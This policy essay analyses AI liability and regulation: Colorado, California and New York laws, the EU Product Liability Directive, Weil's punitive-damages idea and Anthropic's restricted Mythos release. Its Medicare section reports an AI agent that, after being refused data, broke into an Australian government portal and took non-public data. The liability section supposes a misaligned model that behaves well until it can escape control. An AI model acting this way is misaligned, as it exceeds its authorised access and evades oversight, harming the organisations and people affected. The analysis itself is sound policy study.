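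The timetable drew the most widespread complaints. The American Financial Services Association's *AFSA Comment Letter Colorado ADMT Proposed Rules 9.4.2026* (2026) points out that lenders would have only weeks between the final rules and the start date. Crenshaw asks for at least twelve months, or a phased start. The department has replied that it will at first concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", which Crenshaw considers too vague to plan around. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other business groups repeated these concerns at the hearing.

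Consumer groups think the rules are too weak. EPIC, a privacy organisation, called the draft a positive step but testified that many of its provisions would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility. In July it had joined two other groups in asking the department to close loopholes in the statute. The largest gap is the lack of a duty of care, which the legislature removed and the attorney general can't restore by rule.

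The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that xAI's lawsuit could delay the start date, but on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan still gave it as 1 January 2027. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act*, from the law firm Davis Polk, described the date as depending on the attorney general finishing the rules, but the statute's effective-date clause contains no such condition.

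### Frontier safety laws in California and New York

While Colorado was backing away from its discrimination law, two larger states passed laws on catastrophic risk. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes a model has high-impact capabilities. Its strictest requirements apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

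These large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition therefore excludes discrimination, regardless of how many people it affects.

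Before releasing a new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessment. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office within 15 days. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from large developers.

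Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to SB 53, including the $500 million revenue threshold. The act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's new law.

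SB 53 also includes a distributive measure, CalCompute, a publicly owned computing cluster that would widen access to the computing power needed for AI research. It would preferably be housed within the University of California. A consortium of academics, state appointees and others would design it and report to the legislature by 1 January 2027. But the legislature passed SB 53 without funding CalCompute, and that part of the law takes effect only once a budget provides the money. The developers' safety duties took effect without this condition.

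Even with funding, a public cluster might not bring its users close to the frontier. An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for training, manages very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A thousand of them would need

10^26 / (1,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 250 million seconds

or about eight years, to reach SB 53's threshold. A university group could still use such a cluster to test existing models for bias or dangerous abilities, which would serve both fairness and safety.

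### Why the outcomes differed

The number of companies affected is a simpler explanation for the repeal than a willingness among legislators to regulate catastrophe but not discrimination. Perhaps ten developers in the world meet SB 53's thresholds for large developers. Colorado's 2024 Act would have applied to companies throughout the state that used AI to hire, lend or rent, and each had a reason to complain to its local legislator. But the 2026 Act passed even though it covers many of the same companies and has no exemption for small ones, so the number of companies matters mainly in combination with how much each has to do.

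The cost of compliance explains more. If 5,000 Colorado companies each spent a hypothetical $20,000 a year on assessments, the total would be $100 million. Large frontier developers already had staff working on catastrophic risk, and several had published safety frameworks before SB 53 required them, so the law largely made existing practice compulsory. A regional finance company probably had no comparable programme for algorithmic discrimination. But neither side has measured these costs well. Crenshaw complains that the department has published no quantitative estimate even for the much lighter rules of 2026.

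The cost of an assessment also has to be weighed against its benefit. An assessment that stops a lender from wrongly rejecting 200 people a year could easily be worth $20,000, but even a cheap one is a waste if nobody reads it. The 2024 Act did not run long enough to show whether companies would write useful assessments or ones that went unread.

Constitutional objections probably affected the timing of the repeal more than its content. The working group had proposed dropping the main preventive duties before xAI sued, and Polis had wanted changes since 2024. The lawsuit made it riskier to leave the law as it was. A free-speech objection to compulsory disclosures would also apply to SB 53, which requires developers to publish their views on catastrophic risk. The Justice Department's objection to the diversity clause need not arise with a law about pathogens and cyberattacks, which does not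 have to say when companies may consider race.

The politics of discrimination law may help explain the repeal. A year earlier, Trump had told federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact rules, and a Colorado law that covered unequal impact was an obvious target. Americans disagree sharply about when unequal results are unfair, while few defend a company's freedom to help someone build a weapon. However, the federal government was hostile to state AI laws in general. California, which passed the safety law SB 53, also has rules on automated decisions in fields such as hiring and lending that start on 1 January 2027. According to Zweifel-Keegan, these rules generally require a business to let people opt out or appeal to a human reviewer. They reach fewer decisions than Colorado's law because they apply only if software substantially replaces human judgment, but a state can evidently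 pursue both safety and fairness.

The contrast is also weaker if the failed safety bills are included. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required frontier developers to take reasonable care to avoid catastrophic harm. SB 53 was its milder successor. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the agreed amendments removed the ban. All three states thus ended up with duties to disclose in place of a broad legal duty to prevent harm.

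Legislators kept more preventive duties for safety than for fairness. A large frontier developer must still look for catastrophic risks, write a plan to reduce them and follow it, while a Colorado lender no longer has to look for discrimination. The legislature could have kept a smaller duty to check for discrimination by requiring only the largest lenders and employers, and the developers who supply everyone else, to compare results between groups once a year. This would have spared most small companies the expense, and the developer of the credit-scoring system would have had to examine its deduction for short credit histories.

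## The EU Product Liability Directive: who bears the loss when AI causes harm

Liability law makes a company compensate the person it harmed, which also gives the company a reason to prevent further injuries. Fines under the EU AI Act go to public authorities instead. Similarly, if Colorado's attorney general had penalised a lender under the state's 2024 Act, the money would have gone to the state, not to the rejected borrower.

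Suppose a health app with a million subscribers recommends a dangerously wrong dose of medicine to 100 of them each year, and each injury costs €30,000. If the company has to pay, it owes €3 million a year, so it has good reason to spend €1 million on testing that prevents most of the injuries. It can cover the cost of the rest by raising the subscription price. Even the full €3 million would add only €3 a year per subscriber, whereas without liability each injured person would lose €30,000.

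### What the Directive covers

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985 that imposed strict liability for defective products but left it unclear whether software was a product. The new directive expressly includes software, whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud, so an AI developer counts as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity.

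According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, although a substantial software update can count as a new product. The Directive also drops the old law's exclusion of the first €500 of property damage and no longer lets countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for injuries from identical defective items.

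### One person's claim

A self-employed translator in Lyon has diabetes and uses an app that recommends insulin doses. After an update in 2027, the app recommends three times the dose she needs. She injects it, faints on the stairs and breaks her wrist. A Danish company makes the app, using a general-purpose model from a US developer.

She can sue the Danish company. If a defect in the model made the app defective, she can also sue the US developer as the maker of a component. Each is liable to her for the full amount, and they can argue later about how to divide it. Neither can use the terms of service to exclude liability.

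She has to prove that the app was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. To decide this, a court considers how people will foreseeably use the product, whether it keeps learning after its release and whether it meets cybersecurity rules.

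Most of the evidence is on the Danish company's computers. In the Workday case, the court refused to make the software supplier hand over its customers' data or its own bias tests. Under the Directive, the translator must first show that her claim is plausible, perhaps with her hospital record and a screenshot of the recommended dose. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its tests of the update, and to present it in an understandable form. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets.

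The court will presume that the app was defective if any of these is true:

- The company fails to disclose relevant evidence after such an order.
- The app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the injury.

A tripled insulin dose looks like an obvious malfunction. Once she has established the defect, the court will also presume that it caused her injury, because fainting is a typical result of too much insulin. In a less obvious case, the model's technical complexity might make proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. She would then need to show only that a defect was likely, or that it was likely to have caused her injury, and the court would presume it. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

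Companies can fairly object that the presumptions may make them pay for harm they didn't cause, since even a developer often can't explain what a model did. But without the presumptions, the loss would stay with a patient who knows far less about the model and had no say in its design. The presumptions also favor developers who keep good records, because records are the best way to rebut them.

The Directive gives companies a potentially broad defence. A company isn't liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless national law removes this defence. The company's own ignorance isn't enough, but frontier models sometimes behave in ways that surprise the whole field, so users could bear the losses from the systems that experts understand least.

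If the translator wins, she can recover some of her losses but not others. The amounts here are invented.

| Loss | Amount | Can she recover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Private treatment for her wrist | €4,000 | Yes |
| Six weeks of lost earnings | €9,000 | Yes |
| Restoring personal files that the update corrupted | €300 | Yes |
| Pain and distress | Set by the court | If national law allows it |
| A laptop she used only for work, broken in the fall | €1,200 | No |
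| The unused part of her subscription | €120 | No |

An injured person can also recover compensation for medically recognised psychological harm. The court may reduce her award if she was partly at fault, for example by ignoring an on-screen warning.

Strict liability might keep some useful medical software off the market, particularly where a small company can't get insurance. But *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) cites earlier economic work by Viscusi and Moore in which product liability doesn't necessarily hold back innovation. A product whose injuries outweigh its benefits to users is also a poor candidate for protection from liability.

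### Discrimination and pure financial loss

A job applicant like Mobley can't use the Directive to claim compensation for discrimination. According to its preamble, discrimination, invasion of privacy and pure economic loss (financial loss that doesn't follow from an injury or damage to property) do not by themselves create liability. If an AI agent invests a pensioner's savings badly, the pensioner has to rely on contract law or financial regulation. Companies can't claim under the Directive at all.

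These limits stop a single software failure, such as a payment company outage that might cost ten million people €20 each, from producing an enormous number of claims. But they also mean the Directive protects people's bodies much better than their livelihoods. The translator can recover six weeks' earnings because she broke her wrist, while someone who loses a year's earnings to a biased hiring tool needs a separate claim under discrimination law.

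Bias that causes physical injury, by contrast, may support a claim. Suppose a diagnostic model finds 90% of cancers in men but only 80% in women. A woman whose tumour it missed has suffered a personal injury if the delay made her illness worse, and she could argue that the gap makes the product defective. Her main difficulty would be proving causation. The model misses 20 of every 100 cancers in women, but it would still miss about 10 if it worked as well for women as for men. The chance that the gap made the difference in her case is therefore only about 50%, and a court that asks whether causation is more likely than not could go either way.

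### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped claimants recover some of these excluded losses. It would have made fault easier to prove in claims that national law already allowed, including claims by companies and claims for discrimination. It would not have created strict liability or any new right to compensation. The Commission gave the example of someone discriminated against in an AI-assisted recruitment process.

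Under the proposal, an applicant who suspected a high-risk hiring system could have asked a court to order disclosure of evidence about it. If the defendant refused to comply, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached its duty of care. The proposal would also have made causation easier to prove. Suppose the applicant showed that the developer had failed to check its training data as the AI Act requires, that this failure probably influenced the ranking, and that the ranking cost her the job. The court could then have presumed that the failure caused the ranking, without making her trace its effect through the model.

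The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Critics in industry and some national governments had argued that it overlapped with the AI Act and the new product liability rules. That argument was a good reason to drop the parts about physical injury, but not those about discrimination and financial loss, which the Product Liability Directive leaves out. Supporters had wanted to avoid 27 different national approaches to AI claims, but fault-based claims still depend on national law.

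The withdrawal has probably made little difference so far. Much of the proposal relied on breaches of the AI Act's high-risk rules, which don't apply until December 2027. After that, an applicant may show that a developer broke the rules and still lose because she can't prove that the breach affected her.

### Harm larger than a company can pay for

Liability works badly as a deterrent when the possible damage exceeds everything the company owns. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is

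$1 trillion / 1,000 = $1 billion

But a company worth $10 billion can lose only $10 billion, so it expects to pay

$10 billion / 1,000 = $10 million

A precaution that halves the risk is worth $500 million to society but only $5 million to the company's shareholders. If it costs $50 million, the shareholders will be better off without it. Strict liability doesn't solve the problem, because the company would be bankrupt either way, and most victims would receive almost nothing.

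*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by the US law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes collecting some of this money earlier. Ordinary damages would cover only the harm that happened. When an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages that reflect the catastrophe the company risked. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes such a near miss, in which a misaligned system harms people in a way that exposes its misalignment, so the developer can reprogram it or shut it down. A more cautious system might have behaved well until it could escape human control.

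In the example, $990 million of the expected loss goes unpaid. If there is a 50% chance of one near miss that a court can link to the same danger, punitive damages of $1.98 billion would make up the difference, because

50% × $1.98 billion = $990 million

The company would then have a strong reason to buy the $50 million precaution, as long as it also reduced the chance of a near miss.

But if the chance of a near miss were only 5%, the award would have to be $19.8 billion, which the company couldn't pay either. With these numbers, the method fails whenever the chance is below about 10%. Writing for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that liability works poorly for dangers that are unlikely to come with a warning, and that it can't deal with races between companies. If one laboratory's release pushes its rivals to be less careful, a court can't sensibly make that laboratory pay for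 what the rivals do.

Companies might also prevent the near misses without reducing the danger. For example, a developer could train a model to avoid small, embarrassing accidents but leave its underlying goals unchanged. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, his summary of the proposal, Weil agrees that this is a problem. He proposes basing punitive damages on how much preventing small accidents would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If halving the small accidents would also halve that risk, punitive damages should be high, and if it would leave the risk unchanged, there should be no punitive damages. This is the right principle, but a court would struggle to measure the relationship for a catastrophe that has never happened.

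A court would also have to estimate the chance of catastrophe. A jury that put it at 1 in 100,000 would award about a hundredth of the damages in the example. Weil's proposal at least lets the court make its estimate after studying an accident, whereas a tax on dangerous models would need one beforehand. But managers who think their model is safe don't expect a near miss, so the threat of damages may have the least effect on the most overconfident companies.

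It is also hard to justify giving one injured person $1.98 billion for the risk to everyone else. Several US states already take a share of punitive damages, and a legislature could put the money into a fund for future victims. Most EU countries don't award punitive damages, so Weil's proposal would need new legislation there.

Compulsory insurance would deal with overconfident companies better, because an outside insurer would have to judge the risk before any accident. A February 2026 talk listed by Harvard College (2026) combined Weil's punitive damages with strict liability and insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. An insurer could charge more for a model with weak safeguards, or refuse to cover it. Raising the requirement with capability also matters for fairness, because a flat $10 billion requirement would shut out universities and small companies,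 while the largest developers could afford it.

Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. The world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, together held less than $1 trillion in capital in 2025, so in the worst cases a policy would cover only part of the loss.

A shared fund can cover more damage than one company's insurance. Operators of US nuclear plants insure each site for $500 million, and if an accident causes more damage than that, they must all contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. Ten AI companies worth $10 billion each could in theory raise $100 billion, but this would bankrupt them and still cover only a tenth of the damage in the example. A fund also weakens each company's incentive to be careful, because its competitors pay for most of the damage it causes. Basing contributions on each company's risk would help, and sharing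 losses would give the companies a reason to monitor one another.

Whichever method a legislature chooses, the public bears whatever losses the companies and insurers can't pay. Shareholders keep the profits from risks whose losses would fall mostly on people who never used the model. This is a strong argument for regulating the largest dangers in advance as well as relying on lawsuits.

### Why it matters who has the duty

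Regulation also has to target the right company. Laufer and colleagues used game theory to model a developer that makes a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for one field, such as the US developer and the Danish company in the insulin case. The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both. The developer then chooses how much to spend on performance and on safety. The specialist can add to both before selling the product, and the two companies share the revenue.

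Each company tries to maximize its profit and can opt out if it would lose money. Customers pay more for a safer product, so companies provide some safety even without regulation. Costs rise with the square of effort, so each further improvement costs more than the last.

In Laufer and colleagues' basic example, the developer and the specialist split the revenue equally, and customers value safety and performance equally. Without regulation, each company contributes 0.25 units of safety, so the product reaches 0.5. If the regulator makes the specialist responsible for ensuring that the finished product reaches 0.4, the developer stops spending on safety because it knows the specialist must meet that requirement even without its help. The specialist does only the minimum, so the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

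The following results come from solving their equations for this example.

| Minimum safety level | Developer's safety contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.4 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.4 | 0.388 | 0.228 |
| 0.6 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.6 | 0.488 | 0.128 |
| 0.4 for the developer only | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.353 | 0.450 |
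| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.438 | 0.438 |

The weak duty on the specialist reduces safety and moves profit from the specialist to the developer. A stricter duty of 0.6 makes the product safer, but the specialist then does all the safety work and earns about a third of what it earned before.

A duty on the developer avoids both problems. The best result in the table comes from substantial duties on both companies, which double the level of safety and raise both companies' profits. Without regulation, each company would benefit if both did more safety work, but neither can trust the other to keep a promise to do it, and the law makes that promise credible.

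Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak duty on the specialist will backfire whenever costs have this quadratic form and both companies would have spent something on safety and performance anyway. In simulations, letting the companies renegotiate how they share the revenue didn't remove the effect.

The model treats safety as a single number and assumes that a specialist can make up for whatever the developer leaves undone, which isn't true of an AI system's knowledge of pathogens. It also concerns minimum standards, not damages. If courts hold only deployers liable, developers might still have a similar incentive to leave expensive safety work to their customers. The Product Liability Directive makes that harder by letting the translator claim her full loss from either company.

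### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an AI agent caused a loss that neither the EU Directive nor Weil's proposal handles well. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending, without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

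The known costs were therefore mostly the time that public employees spent investigating the breach and securing the portal. If the same thing happened in an EU country in 2027, the Product Liability Directive would not cover those costs, because the victim would be a government agency, not a natural person, and its loss would be financial. OpenAI was also running the agent internally, so it could argue that it had not placed a product on the market or put one into service. Even if the agent had copied patients' files, the Directive would not compensate the patients for the loss of privacy alone, though data protection law might.

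Australian law is no clearer. The law firm Mallesons' *AI & Liability* notes that the country has no general legislation on liability for damage caused by AI. Astris Law's *When Your AI Agent Gets It Wrong, Who Carries the Can?* (2026) concludes from decided cases that the business that deployed an agent will most likely be liable for its mistakes. Here OpenAI both developed and deployed the agent, so there was no second company to hold liable. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie explains that criminal law is a poor fit because an agent can't have intent and a prosecutor would have to prove that the company did.

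The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologised in September and promised money for Australian cyber defences and a local response task force. That may be worth more than the agency lost. But a promise made under political pressure does not give the victim a right to compensation, and a small clinic with the same loss would have had much less leverage.

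The breach also shows a gap in Weil's proposal. An agent that breaks into a government system after being refused data elsewhere is a plausible warning of worse to come. But a court can award punitive damages only if someone sues, and only someone with a legally recognised loss can sue. If a near miss causes no such loss, no court will consider the danger.

The victim also has to know about the breach. OpenAI had documented it internally by 12 August but did not email the agency until 10 September, nearly twelve weeks after the breach. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) describes the government's response, which includes work on compulsory reporting of AI incidents and a possible offence for developers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct. Compulsory reporting would help injured people find out whom to sue,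 and regulators would learn of near misses that never reach a court.

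## Claude Mythos Preview: limiting a dangerous model to chosen organisations

A developer can keep a dangerous model away from most people before it causes trouble, whereas damages and incident reports come afterwards. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar.

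### Who got the model, and when

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven partners: the cloud and software companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services; the device and chip makers Apple, NVIDIA and Broadcom; the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other, unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

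By then the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model independently and found that it could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network, which no earlier model had done. The evidence of the model's abilities therefore doesn't come only from the company, which has an obvious commercial motive for calling its product too powerful to sell. The law firm CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* acknowledges that some people will dismiss the announcement as publicity.

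The US government wanted the model for itself and resisted giving it to others. In April, the White House was negotiating to use it in federal agencies while other officials were trying to blacklist Anthropic as a supply chain risk, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The White House then opposed a plan to add about 70 companies. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that officials thought Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, and that the National Security Agency was already using the model. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reply that "compute is not a constraint". If capacity was short, each new company could have slowed the government's own work, giving officials a selfish reason as well as a security reason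 to keep the group small.

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the project was adding about 150 organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. That brought the total to roughly 200.

Ten days later, the government issued a legal order barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from two models the company had by then developed. These were Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and Fable 5, a public model with stronger safeguards. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026) reports that some organisations, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept access to the older Mythos Preview. Anthropic did not explain how it decided who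 could keep it.

Anthropic first restored Mythos 5 to certain US organisations, according to Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (2026). The US government lifted the export controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). The government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

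### The European Union's five-month wait

The European Commission asked for access to the model in the spring and held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting it. In *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, Schaefer (2026) describes anger in Brussels over this, with members of the European Parliament insisting that Europe must not be shut out. Leading US banks already had the model, while European banks could not use it to test their defences. Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank also demanded access.

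In May OpenAI offered its own specialised security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to the Commission's AI Office and to European governments and businesses, along with briefings from its engineers. George Osborne, the former British chancellor who leads OpenAI's work with governments, said that AI laboratories should not be "the sole arbiters of cyber safety". The offer was useful, but it was easier to make than an offer of Mythos Preview would have been, because OpenAI's model was less dangerous. On a US government test of cyber ability, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and Mythos Preview scored 57.2.

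At the start of June, Anthropic agreed to give ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to the model. The US order came while the two sides were still settling how ENISA would keep that access secure, and on 19 June ENISA learned that it would not get the model. It received Mythos 5 in September, five months after the original announcement, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. ENISA had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. This comparison reflects worse on Anthropic than the one in May, because OpenAI had itself warned about Astra's cyber abilities. But the US order explains some of the delay, and OpenAI did not face an equivalent ban on foreign users.

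European defenders still had other models to use in the meantime. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the European Parliament that companies were successfully fixing flaws with weaker models already on the market, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

Access has since widened, mostly for people who can prove that they work in security. In August Anthropic added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, its code-scanning product. In October it opened an expanded verification programme, where security teams can apply for three levels of access, and moved Glasswing's members into one of those levels. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced on 30 November that verified US government security teams could use the latest version, Mythos 5.2. A newer version already existed when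 ENISA received Mythos 5, but Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* notes that the agency did not get it.

### What happened to the participants' software

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) offers the best evidence so far on what the restricted release achieved. Mosk collected about 177,000 software vulnerabilities that companies and researchers had disclosed between January 2024 and October 2026. Most come from the international system that gives each flaw an identifier, and 720 come only from China's national database. The records usually show who found a flaw, and Mosk added two catalogues of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

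He mainly compares 13 Glasswing companies (the launch partners, including Anthropic, plus IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese companies, from six months before the launch to six months after. Anthropic's terms had excluded Chinese-owned companies since September 2025, so none of them could join Glasswing later and distort the comparison.

The method compares growth rates. Suppose Glasswing companies went from 30 disclosures a month to 72, which is 2.4 times as many, while Chinese companies went from 10 to 11, or 1.1 times as many. The estimated effect of access would be

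2.4 / 1.1 = 2.2

or about 120% more disclosures than expected. Mosk's actual estimate is also about 120%, or 36 extra disclosures per company each month. Serious flaws increased most, to about two and a half times the expected number. When he pretended that the programme had started a year earlier, the effect vanished, as it should.

Mosk thinks it unlikely that the companies were publishing old flaws they had held back, because the typical time between registering a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22. The companies' own teams also went from finding about 4 flaws a month to 32. Suppliers fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, although this covers only flaws they had disclosed. Anthropic said in the spring that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, while Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 companies. Many of the rest may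 still be unfixed.

Mosk repeated the comparison with 26 large companies outside China, stopping in May because some of them may have joined in June.

| Outcome for Glasswing companies | Compared with Chinese companies | Compared with large non-Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | Up about 120% | Up about 40% |
| Share exploited within one month | Down 0.9 points, from 1.4% | No significant change |
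| Share exploited within three months | No significant change | Down 1.2 points, from 1.9% |
| Share already exploited when disclosed | Down 0.8 points, from 1.2% | Down 0.9 points, from 1.4% |
| Number exploited | Too few Chinese cases for some estimates | No significant change |

The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited fell mostly because the companies disclosed more flaws. If attackers use 10 of 700 disclosed flaws, the share is 1.4%. If the companies then disclose 1,400 flaws and attackers use the same 10, the share falls to 0.7% without any drop in attacks. Mosk found that the number of exploited flaws did not change significantly, and he calls the fall in the share "suggestive". His data can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall. It is reassuring that publishing so many more flaws did not visibly help attackers in the first few months.

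The Chinese companies are an awkward comparison group. They are much smaller, and before the launch even the 27 best-known ones each disclosed about 5 flaws a month, compared with 29 for a Glasswing company. Chinese law requires them to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what researchers may share abroad. They also had Chinese AI models, so the study measures the advantage of Mythos Preview over weaker AI rather than over no AI. Exploitation is especially hard to compare, because the first evidence of an attack typically appears 175 days after disclosure for Chinese products and on the day of disclosure for Glasswing companies.

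These differences matter less if they stayed constant, because the method compares changes. Mosk found no sign that China had tightened its disclosure rules around the launch. Still, the effect is much smaller in the comparison with non-Chinese companies, which is a reason for caution. Some of the gap is probably due to timing, because that comparison covers only the programme's first two months and the effect grew later. But some may come from differences between Chinese and Western companies unrelated to the model.

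### What happened to outside researchers

Large software companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report flaws. From April, these researchers were competing without Mythos Preview against in-house teams that had it. Mosk followed 7,237 outsiders who had earned credit for at least one flaw in 2024. Those who had worked only on Glasswing companies' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch than researchers who had never worked on it.

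The 57% drop applies to one set of specialists. They usually reported few flaws to begin with, so for the most exposed researchers it amounts to about one fewer report every two years. Some of the drop may also be the continuation of a decline that began in 2025. Total outside reports to the Glasswing companies roughly tripled, mainly because of newcomers.

The specialists kept looking for flaws and reported about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese companies' code, so organisations without the model may have gained some extra attention from skilled people. Mosk did not measure what the specialists earned. If the companies they moved to pay smaller bounties, the specialists may have borne part of the cost of everyone else's protection through lost income.

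### Protection and inequality

The study gives fairly good evidence that the chosen companies found and fixed many more serious flaws. People far beyond those companies benefit too, because a hospital in Kenya that uses an ordinary web browser gets the same repair as a bank in New York. But a repair helps only people who install it, and Mosk could not observe who did. He also could not show that attacks fell.

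On inequality, the study shows that a gap opened between the Glasswing companies and Chinese ones. The Chinese companies' disclosures did not fall, so at least by this measure their products did not become less safe in absolute terms. But attackers who exploit flaws in Chinese products mostly target routers and cameras, many of which belong to households and small businesses. Those owners had no say in the gap, and they are now less well protected than they would have been if the manufacturer had been eligible.

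The study provides much less evidence about the European banks and hospitals that complained loudest in 2026. They mainly use software rather than sell it, so a count of disclosed flaws can't measure how much they lost by waiting.

### The case for a small trusted group

Every additional user gives attackers another way to reach the model. Suppose each organisation has a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of letting an attacker use its account. The chance of at least one such breach in a year is about 5% with 50 organisations, 18% with 200 and 63% with 1,000. A breached account is less serious than a stolen copy of the model because Anthropic can notice the misuse and cut it off, although an attacker might need only a few hours of access.

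A small group of organisations can also protect many people. Most of the world's computers run software from a few suppliers, so giving the model to Microsoft, Google and Apple does more good than giving it to a thousand typical businesses. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the organisations it added in June, a major attack on any one of them could affect more than 100 million people.

By June, Anthropic was saying that the main difficulty had become checking and repairing flaws rather than finding them. If thousands of new users each sent reports to the same volunteer maintaining an open-source program, the volunteer could miss the urgent ones.

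Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, defended the choice of testers on similar grounds. He told Schaefer that Anthropic might want only the best external testers, while limiting leaks and bureaucracy. He said the UK's AI Security Institute had a proven record, whereas the EU's AI Office was an "unknown quantity". That was a fair reason to start with the British institute, but it weakens with each month that passes, because an agency needs access to models to build a record of testing them.

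### The case for equal access

The most persuasive argument for wider access is that it would improve safety. Microsoft can repair Windows, but it won't examine the booking system that a contractor wrote for a regional hospital ten years ago. Only the hospital, or someone working for it, will do that. Excluding such organisations does not reduce the number of flaws in their systems, and attackers look for easy targets.

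In Mosk's data, individual researchers found about 53% of all disclosed flaws and the companies' own teams only 4%, although the finder is unknown for more than a quarter. A programme that excluded independent researchers therefore kept the tool from people who do much of the world's defensive work. Some would be hard to vet, but many have years of published and credited discoveries.

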